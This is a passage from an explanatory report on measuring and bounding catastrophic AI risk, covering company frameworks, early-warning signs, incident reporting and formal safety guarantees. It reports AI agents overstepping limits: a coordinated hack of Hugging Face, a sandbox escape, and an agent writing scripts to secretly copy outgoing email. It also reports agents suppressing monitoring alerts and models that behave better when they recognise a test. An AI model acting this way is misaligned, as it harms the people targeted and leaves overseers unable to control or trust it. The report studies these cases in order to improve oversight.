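These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The researchers work at SaferAI, which develops quantitative risk models, and they based their criteria on a framework from the same group. Someone who doubted that AI risk can be quantified would weight the criteria differently. But the finding that no company stated an acceptable probability doesn't depend on the weights.

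OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes a section on deciding which risks to accept and adds tiers for manipulation and loss of control. The company still treats its Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### What happened when Astra reached the Critical level

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 revision, called the High cyber threshold vague and said the Critical one sounded extremely high. One of OpenAI's models reached the Critical threshold less than a year and a half after the revision.

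In early August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. By August 18 it had imposed its strictest isolation rules on work with Astra and begun monitoring all use of the model with tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If the monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

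A significant amount of Astra work stayed on hold until it could meet the new rules. OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI attributes the slowdown to both Astra and the Hugging Face incident, so the threshold was not the only cause.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it has broadly deployed. The company limited access to the model's most powerful cyber tools and warned that its safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

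Crossing the threshold was therefore expensive, but it delayed the release by weeks at most. Stelling and colleagues had read the framework as a commitment to "halt further development" at the Critical level. OpenAI halted some of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls. It can argue that those controls were good enough, but the framework sets no maximum acceptable risk that an outsider could use to check that claim. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework.

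### Safety goals in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators accept a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour for each type of equipment failure that would probably destroy an airliner. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those resulted from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. To set the limit, regulators assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred potentially catastrophic types of failure and divided this risk equally among them. A separate rule forbids designs in which any single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

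In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than a thousandth to nearby residents' existing risk of being killed in an accident. Its working target for the reactor itself is no more than one accident that damages the core in 10,000 years of operation.

An AI company could not copy the aviation calculation, because nobody has a complete list of the ways its models might cause a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues point out that the traditional methods assume engineers can identify most failures in advance. Language models work in far more varied conditions, and their errors can look like correct answers. A leading AI model may also be out of date within months, whereas an aircraft design stays in service for decades.

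This makes it hard to show that an AI system meets a safety goal, but a government could still set one before reliable estimates exist, because deciding how many deaths to tolerate is a political judgement. At present, companies can treat the lack of evidence as a reason to go ahead with a release. If the government required them to prove that they met the goal, uncertainty would become a reason to delay.

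### Are rough numbers better than none?

The main objection to quantitative risk models for AI is false precision. A figure such as $67.9 billion looks like a measurement, and people may repeat it without mentioning that it comes from assumptions. A company could also adjust its assumptions until the result fell below the limit.

The history of the Reactor Safety Study supports both sides. In 1978 reviewers found that it had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the nuclear regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. That March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misunderstood what was happening. The study's totals were unreliable, but it had correctly identified small leaks and human error as important causes of accidents.

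The cyber model, too, is most useful for showing which conclusions are fragile. The harm from public access stays above $1 billion even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. All the estimates of extra harm would have to be almost 70 times too high to change that result. The conclusion about vetted customers is much weaker, because it would reverse if the remaining danger were just over three times the researchers' estimate. A company relying on vetting would therefore need evidence that criminals could not get through it.

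A purely verbal threshold has the same uncertainty, but it is harder to see. Two experts who disagree about whether a model provides "meaningful" help may never discover why, whereas if one thinks it doubles the number of attacks and the other thinks it adds 10%, they at least know what to measure. Stelling and colleagues add that a published number makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards.

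This is a good reason to calculate the numbers, but a weaker reason to base decisions on them alone. Anterola and colleagues also say their model should inform thresholds rather than determine what a company can release. They were right not to give a total for biology, where they would have had to invent nearly every input.

### The dispute over marginal risk

In the invented example, AI added $800 million to the harm that criminals would have done anyway. But if a rival's model already provides the same help, the marginal risk of releasing a second one (the risk it adds to what already exists) might be close to zero.

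The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed both allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent ones. Anthropic wrote that in this case it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" for its own model. This reasoning makes sense for a single decision, because a criminal needs only one model and restricting the second would mostly inconvenience honest customers.

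Stelling and colleagues object that this ties safety standards to whatever the industry does. If each company could release a model 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one available, the danger would be 2.6 times as high after ten releases, even if every company followed the rule. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons, for example, uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, so later releases by other companies do not change the comparison.

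The argument for marginal risk also applies only to misuse. If two companies each run agents that might break out of a test environment, the second company's agents do not become safer because the first company's are dangerous. The two risks add up, and the agents might even cooperate.

### Can a limit on each model catch failures of many?

OpenAI had never rated a model Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its earlier systems had reached only High, and Astra was not involved in the attack, according to *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026). Hundreds of agents carried out the attack together, and tests of single agents can miss such coordination.

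Capability thresholds are also a poor guide to what a model will tend to do. In AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. A test of whether it could carry out such attacks when asked would not have measured that tendency.

Limits on the risk from individual models don't limit the total risk. If 30 models each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be 26%, even though every developer could say its own risk was low.

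The expected death toll rises when failures are connected. Suppose a city has ten hospitals, each using a different AI system with a 1% chance a year of failing for a day. If one system fails, ambulances go elsewhere and five people die. The expected toll is 0.05 deaths a year for each system, or 0.5 for the city. Now suppose all ten systems depend on the same data centre, which has a 0.5% chance a year of failing. If it fails, all the hospitals lose their systems together, ambulances have nowhere to go, and 500 people die. That adds 2.5 expected deaths a year, five times the total from the separate failures. An assessment of any one system would probably leave out this added risk.

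The cyber model has the same gap. It adds up the ten kinds of attack as if they were separate, although passwords stolen in one attack can make another possible. Anterola and colleagues say a better model would represent those connections. They also warn that if agents could launch attacks on their own, the number of attempts might depend on the AI's capability rather than the number of criminals.

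Nuclear power has shown how risk limits set for each machine can fail. In 2011 a tsunami flooded backup power equipment for several reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three of them melted down. If core damage had been an independent 1 in 10,000 risk for each of the three that year, the chance of it happening in all of them would have been one in a trillion.

A limit that covered coordinated failure would have to apply to the whole group. A health ministry could cap the share of hospitals that depend on one model or data centre, and a developer could test thousands of agents together before running that many together. Some rules need no estimate of probability. After the July incident, OpenAI redesigned its network controls so that breaking into one service should not be enough to reach the internet. This safeguard, like the aviation rule about single failures, applies whatever the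 model's test scores are, but it works only if the remaining barriers don't share a weakness.

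## Early warning signs and how reliable they are

Some precautions are too disruptive to keep up all the time. A hospital can always store paper charts, but it can't cancel operations for a year in case its software fails. Its managers would want a warning early enough to act on. They would also need to know how often danger comes without a warning and how often the warning is false.

### Why a good test can be wrong in most of its alarms

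Suppose a program checks every day whether a hospital's AI agents are about to do something dangerous. Danger is present on 1% of days. The program detects 90% of the dangerous days, but it also raises a false alarm on 10% of the safe ones. Over 10,000 days, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No danger | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |

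The program raises 1,080 alarms, and 90 of them, or about 8%, are correct. Most are false because safe days outnumber dangerous ones 99 to 1. If danger were present on only one day in 10,000, about one alarm in 1,100 would be correct. The lack of an alarm is more informative, since danger is present on only 10 of the 8,920 days without one, or about 0.1%.

An 8% chance of danger may still justify a response. If an engineer can check an alarm in an hour, finding each real danger takes an average of 12 hours of work. But if every alarm means switching off the software in a hundred hospitals, managers will probably start ignoring alarms. They could instead wait until a second, independent program also raised an alarm. About 45% of these joint alarms would be right, but both programs would raise an alarm on only 81% of dangerous days. If the two programs ran on the same model, they would share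 mistakes, so the second would add less.

There is no AI catastrophe on record, so researchers can check a warning sign only against smaller events or other kinds of disaster.

### Capability tests

A rising test score can show that models are approaching a dangerous ability. One such score is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

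Suppose a government had decided that agents able to complete a 40-hour task would be dangerous. Going from 12 hours to 40 takes about 1.7 doublings, and estimates of the doubling time since 2024 range from about three months to just over four. The government would therefore have had five to seven months' warning, which is long enough to write an emergency rule but probably not to build a vaccine factory.

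A model may never use an ability it has, so an alarm based on ability alone will often be false. It can also miss danger, because a model may be good at something nobody thought to test.

#### When the test runs out

A test can't warn of further gains in capability once models reach the top of its range. METR could establish only that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks. Those tasks might not distinguish a model with a true horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 200, so this warning sign is least reliable for the most capable models.

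Longer tests are slow to build. If METR wanted 50 tasks that each took a person a working month, and paid three people to attempt each one, the attempts would take about 24,000 hours. Twelve people could do that in a year. In the same year, a horizon that doubled every four months would grow eightfold.

#### When the model recognises the test

Other tests measure what a model tends to do instead of what it can do. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and they may then behave better than they would elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in only about 0.2% of tests, and running more tests of the same kind won't bring their estimate closer to 1%.

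Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that many alarming results come from staged experiments, in which researchers add conflicting instructions, threats of shutdown or chances to evade oversight. These experiments can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

Monitoring agents during real work avoids some of these problems if the agents don't interfere with the monitor. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press article in Broadband Breakfast, says California's attorney general noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents silenced the hospital's program on half of the dangerous days it would otherwise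 have caught, its detection rate would fall from 90% to 45%.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Nuclear regulators use near misses to estimate accident rates without waiting for accidents. In 1978, reviewers criticised the Reactor Safety Study and recommended closer study of events at working reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme the following year.

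When something goes wrong at a reactor, analysts start with the equipment that failed. They then use a model of the plant to calculate the probability, p, that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and let the core be damaged. The event counts as a precursor if p is at least 1 in a million. Adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of the accident rate:

accident rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

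Here T is the total years the reactors operated. Suppose 500 reactor-years produce three precursors, with probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000. The probabilities add up to 0.012, which implies one accident in about 42,000 reactor-years. With no accidents in 500 reactor-years, the rule of three could show only that the accident rate was probably below one in 167 reactor-years.

The results depend heavily on a few bad events. The programme's first study, covering 1969 to 1979, estimated one severe accident every 220 to 590 reactor-years. The earlier Reactor Safety Study had estimated about one every 20,000 reactor-years. Much of the difference came from a handful of events, including the accident at Three Mile Island. The nuclear industry thought the new estimate was far too high.

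News of a precursor also has to reach the people who need it. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misunderstood what was happening. The reactor was at low power, and they recovered. Eighteen months later, the same kind of failure and the same confusion led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

#### The email scripts

*Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, describes a near miss involving an OpenAI agent, which the company disclosed on November 18, 2026. During a training run on October 17, an internal research model was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, it replaced its record of the work with a summary, which agents routinely do when the record gets too long.

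The summary correctly described the fitness document, but the agent began looking for a script about vehicle costs, which nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find one, it assumed a colleague had rebuilt its working environment, and it wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized address. It never ran the scripts, and OpenAI's automatic monitoring found them. OpenAI suspects the cause was training meant to help models resist prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), but the Hindustan Times reports that the company is uncertain.

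Analysing this with nuclear regulators' methods would require estimates of how likely the agent was to run the scripts, how likely monitoring was then to fail to stop it, and how likely the copied email was to lead to serious harm. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these. The route from copied email to mass deaths is especially unclear.

The case is more useful as evidence of a possible common cause, because so many agents summarise their work this way. If summarising went wrong once in ten million times, and agents did it a hundred million times a day, about ten agents a day would start doing something nobody had asked for.

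#### The missing records

Precursor analysis also needs a fairly complete list of events. In a lawsuit filed on November 16, California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these allegations. If they are correct, the public knew about no more than a third of the incidents.

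Outsiders discovered one of these warning signs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

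Counts of incidents are hard to interpret even when researchers collect them consistently. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. That was about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5, in March. If people were using 20% more agents in August than in March, the number of incidents per agent fell. The July attack may also have led people to report incidents they would previously have ignored.

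#### Do small accidents predict large ones?

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion.

The evidence that minor accidents predict major ones is weak. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that fatal accidents in Finnish construction tended to be more common in years when non-fatal ones were less common. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel concluded that BP had wrongly treated its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery's processes were safe. Measures that prevent injuries such as falls on stairs do little to prevent process failures such as a tower overflowing with fuel.

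Small accidents are a better guide to a large one when they share its cause, as the stuck valves did. If an agent gets around its network restrictions to cheat on a test, a more dangerous agent could exploit the same weakness.

A fall in the number of small AI incidents would not necessarily mean that systems had become safer. Christiano's argument about correlated failure implies that the number could also fall because systems had become better at avoiding detection.

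### Slower recovery before a collapse

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a collapse. This is called critical slowing down, and in principle it requires no knowledge of what will cause the collapse. The simplest model is

dx/dt = −λx + random shocks

Here x is how far the system is from its normal state and λ is how quickly it returns. As the system approaches a tipping point, λ falls towards zero.

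Suppose x measures how far a computer network's response time is from normal, and the recovery rate λ is 0.5 per hour. Half of any disturbance disappears in about 1.4 hours. If a growing load reduces λ to 0.05, the same recovery takes 14 hours. Disturbances then accumulate, so typical swings become about three times as large. The correlation between successive hourly readings also rises from 0.61 to 0.95. An operator could look for these changes without deliberately disturbing the network.

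Stephen Carpenter and colleagues showed the effect in a real ecosystem in 2011. They gradually added predatory fish to a lake and found statistical warnings in its algae more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

The evidence from networks is mixed. Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues found signs of critical slowing down in measurements from western North America's power grid before its blackout on August 10, 1996. But in a 2016 study, Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues found no critical slowing down before stock market crashes, although prices did become more variable.

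Nobody appears to have shown that this method can predict the collapse of a network of deployed AI agents. It might suit a service whose load grows gradually, but it would not have predicted the CrowdStrike outage, because a defective update can crash a computer that was working normally a second earlier. A large enough shock can also make a system collapse while it is still far from a tipping point. And the operator needs many measurements before conditions change, which may be impossible if developers replace the agents every few months.

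The false-alarm rate is another gap in the evidence. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings warned in 2012 that researchers who look for warning signs only in systems that collapsed will find some by chance. To learn how often the signs are false, researchers would also have to examine similar systems that survived.

### Who has to report an incident?

Governments can learn from near misses only if someone tells them. The deadlines differ:

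| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" |
| Voluntary EU code of practice for those models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
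| EU AI Act, high-risk systems such as some medical software | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, usually 15 for anything else |

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems will begin in December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

#### What the laws leave out

SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents". WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) says these include behaviour that materially risks death or loss of control, but under the law a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The main provision that can cover a near miss applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.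 The email scripts would probably not have qualified.

Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" either, Mission Local reports. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had used the incident to argue for stronger rules on sharing information.

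OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the law required this but may not cover future incidents. The EU definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), applies when a malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" serious harm or certain violations of fundamental rights, so a near miss may not count.

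The deadlines also start late. Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, a company's time to report runs only from when it is aware of a possible incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its AI was responsible (Taylor Wessing, 2025). It can then submit an incomplete report and add details later. Because OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents, a deadline of this kind would not have started until the Hugging Face attack was over. Such reports can help prevent later failures, but they come too late to stop one already under way. If a failure doubled every six hours, it would double 60 times in the 15 days SB 53 allows.

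The public will see little of what companies report in California. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. From January 2027, the emergency office must produce an annual summary with the companies' names removed. Outside researchers would struggle to use these summaries for precursor analysis, which depends on the details of each event.

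### Did the warning shots change behaviour?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Mission Local reports that the company had detected irregular activity in May. In June, staff investigated an alert but let the tests continue. These warnings came weeks before the attack, but the company did not respond adequately.

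OpenAI has since changed some of its procedures. On September 16 it published a framework for disclosing such incidents "even when significance is uncertain" (Reuters, in Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). It released its first six reports under it soon afterwards (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Inc. Russia reports that the company has also set up a round-the-clock response system and will give four outside research groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material.

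It is harder to tell whether these changes have made OpenAI's agents safer. California alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped its sandbox during training. Monitoring detected this within minutes, but according to the complaint, the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. In October, monitoring caught the email scripts before the agent used them. Comparing the number of disclosed incidents before and after July would not answer the question, because OpenAI also changed its disclosure rules.

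The lawsuit blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its models had reached the internet by mistake during tests. In one, real computers installed a malicious software package that Mythos 5 had uploaded. These incidents support OpenAI's claim that the problem is widespread, but they don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

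Governments have moved more slowly. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On November 18, the state published recommendations for new legislation, including safety standards and ways to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*), but these do not change what companies have to report.

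The lawsuit could also discourage reporting, since one of its most damaging figures is the number of incidents that OpenAI disclosed to investigators. To encourage reporting, American aviation regulators protect pilots from penalties for many unintentional violations if they report them to NASA within ten days. The European Commission offers less protection, telling AI companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Full immunity would probably produce more reports, but it would also remove a reason to prevent incidents.

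## Whether the worst case can be bounded in advance

People would need less warning of an AI that could do only a little damage. A bound is the most harm an AI could do if it behaved as badly as it can. This is different from the probability of harm. For example, an automatic door that bumps into someone every day has a high probability of harm but a low bound.

A useful bound also has to cover all copies of a system combined. If one warehouse robot can injure at most one person an hour, a million robots with the same fault can injure up to a million people an hour.

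### Behaviour and reach

A bound can limit either an AI's behaviour, meaning what it will do, or its reach, meaning what it is connected to and can affect. A program that sorts X-rays on an isolated hospital computer has a bound on reach, so its worst case doesn't depend on how well it behaves.

OpenAI uses both alignment and security measures. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that alignment makes harmful actions less likely, while security measures restrict what a system can access or affect. Only the security measures could bound the worst case, because making harmful actions less likely doesn't limit how much harm they could do.

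OpenAI relies most on limiting what a model can reach when it has the least trust in the model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and that the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. It runs them in virtual machines on computers cut off from the internet, and has its strongest models try to break out. These tests can reveal holes but can't prove that there are none, because a better model might find one that the others missed.

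A bound on reach is harder to keep after training. Customers want agents that can read their email, run code and buy things, so a company has to give its agents more access to make them useful. OpenAI says alignment and system-level controls become more important as that happens. A company therefore depends more on its agents' good behaviour just as the number of copies in use rises. Even an AI that can only send text has some indirect reach, because it may persuade a reader to do something it can't do itself.

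In late 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, also proposed limiting ability, through common standards for how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. The limits could change as safety techniques improve. They argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if it became too capable for them to understand.

OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity does not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Even if they were perfectly enforced, an AI no more capable than people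 could do many of the terrible things people can do, so limiting its ability would not bound the harm it could cause.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for mathematical guarantees for AI systems. Its 17 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, think testing alone can't provide enough assurance. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The authors hope for progress like that in bridge building. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

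A guaranteed safe system would have three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks the AI against the specification in the world model and produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of failure.

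#### A pump with a hard limit

Suppose an AI decides how much painkiller a hospital pump gives a patient each hour. A mechanical limiter, which the AI cannot adjust, lets through at most 2 mg at a time. The patient's body removes half of the drug every hour, and more than 5 mg in the body at once is dangerous.

If A is the amount in the body just after a dose, the world model is

next A ≤ A/2 + 2

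The specification requires that A, the amount of drug in the patient, never exceed 5 mg. To prove this, suppose the patient has at most 4 mg now. An hour later at most 2 mg will be left, and the next dose can add at most 2 mg, which makes 4 mg again. The patient starts with none of the drug, so the amount can never exceed 4 mg. The proof makes no assumption about the AI, so it holds even if the AI is faulty or hostile.

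The mathematics relies on an assumption about how quickly the patient removes the drug. Someone with failing kidneys might remove only 10% each hour. The same pump could then raise the amount in their body to 2 mg, 3.8 mg and, by the third dose, a dangerous 5.4 mg. The mathematics would still be correct for a world model that didn't match the patient. The specification also doesn't rule out doses that are too small, which could be fatal if the pump were delivering a drug to keep up the patient's blood pressure.

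#### An agent on the open internet

Suppose an AI agent has a web browser and a company credit card, and the specification is that it must never cause a death. Engineers would need formal definitions of "cause" and "death", and a world model that covered every website the agent might use and every person who might read its messages. If the agent ordered a chemical, the outcome could depend on who opened the parcel.

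Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on all kinds of facts about the world. Engineers could instead measure something easier, such as the number of complaints, but an AI might then find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm.

Long tasks make the guarantee weaker. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

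(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed probability is 99% over 100 steps, 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If each exchange counted as a step, the guaranteed probability would be below 0.1%. The true probability could be much higher, but the proof wouldn't establish that.

#### Objections and replies

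The most obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. The verifier can check the specification against a range of possible human behaviour, so the model doesn't have to predict exactly what people will do. The pump's proof treats the AI this way, since it covers any dose the AI might request.

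They also argue that an AI capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This is less convincing, because the verifier's model has to cover every plan that might work, while an attacker needs to understand the world only well enough to carry out one.

Finally, they reply that any approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. Making them explicit is an advantage, but they could still be false.

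Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that a proof about a physical system is only as reliable as the measurements behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical hardware. They suggest building verified systems from the hardware up and starting with narrow tasks. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Like the pump's limiter, it would limit what an order could do, whoever or whatever sent it, though an attacker could still look for an older machine without that limit.

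#### Progress since 2024

The verifier has probably advanced most. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the proof writing. Two months after their paper appeared, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof system had solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that a computer could check. AI systems have since become much better at writing such proofs.

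Engineers can't use a better proof writer to check whether they have described a patient's kidneys correctly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". It also describes research on turning some of what an AI has learned into ordinary code that engineers can verify. This won't work for everything. A physicist might write a program that steers a rocket, but not one that reproduces exactly how she recognises her mother. Nobody appears to have produced a formal guarantee for a general-purpose agent on the open internet.

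### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought some systems would eventually have serious accidents however carefully people ran them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, he identified two properties that are dangerous together. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack for anyone to intervene.

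A university is complex, but a mistake in one department rarely brings down the others. A dam is tightly coupled, but people understand fairly well how it works. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw and do damage before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare. He also thought extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity.

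Microsoft's email outage in November 2026 fits Perrow's description well. A hidden defect, missing capacity, redirected traffic and a broken barrier between parts of the system together caused a failure that none would have caused alone. If Perrow was right, no list of possible failures will ever be complete, so a limit that depends on such a list does not bound the worst case. He proposed judging systems partly by the worst they could do. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but was willing to keep and improve systems such as chemical plants and air traffic control.

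#### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control centres, US Navy aircraft carriers and other organisations that ran dangerous, complex systems with remarkably few serious accidents.

Perrow argued that complexity and tight coupling require opposite styles of management. People need freedom to improvise when a problem is unfamiliar, but they must follow orders at once when a process moves fast. The Berkeley researchers found that carrier crews could do both. They followed the chain of command in routine work, but at busy moments authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing that looked unsafe. The crews also trained constantly.

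In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used the history of US nuclear weapons to compare research on high reliability with Perrow's theory. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at something climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan had expected the research on high reliability to explain the American safety record better, but after finding many such near misses he sided largely with Perrow.

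Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, since a long period without a disaster could always mean that the disaster just hasn't happened yet. The Berkeley studies show that good organisations can make accidents rare, but not that the harm from an accident has a limit.

Their findings may also transfer poorly to AI companies. A carrier crew does similar work for years, while developers replace their models every few months. And any sailor on deck could raise the alarm, but none of the 1,200 agents involved in the July incident alerted a human.

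### Safety cases

A safety case is a less demanding way to argue for a limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

For the hospital pump, the main claim might be that no patient on a particular ward will ever have more than 5 mg of the drug in their body. It would depend on claims like these:

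| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The limiter never passes more than 2 mg an hour | Repeated tests of the mechanism |
| The AI cannot change the limiter | Inspection of the wiring and software |
| Every patient removes at least 40% of the drug each hour | A kidney test before treatment |
| No patient gets the drug from another source | Checks of medical records |

At 40%, the amount in the body would level off at 5 mg. Writing the case makes the assumption about kidneys visible, so a reviewer can ask what happens if a patient's kidneys get worse during treatment.

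The pump's safety case is meant to establish a maximum, but many safety cases are meant to show only that the risk is low enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. A company could meet that standard even if a catastrophe were possible, provided it was unlikely enough.

#### OpenAI's proposal for training

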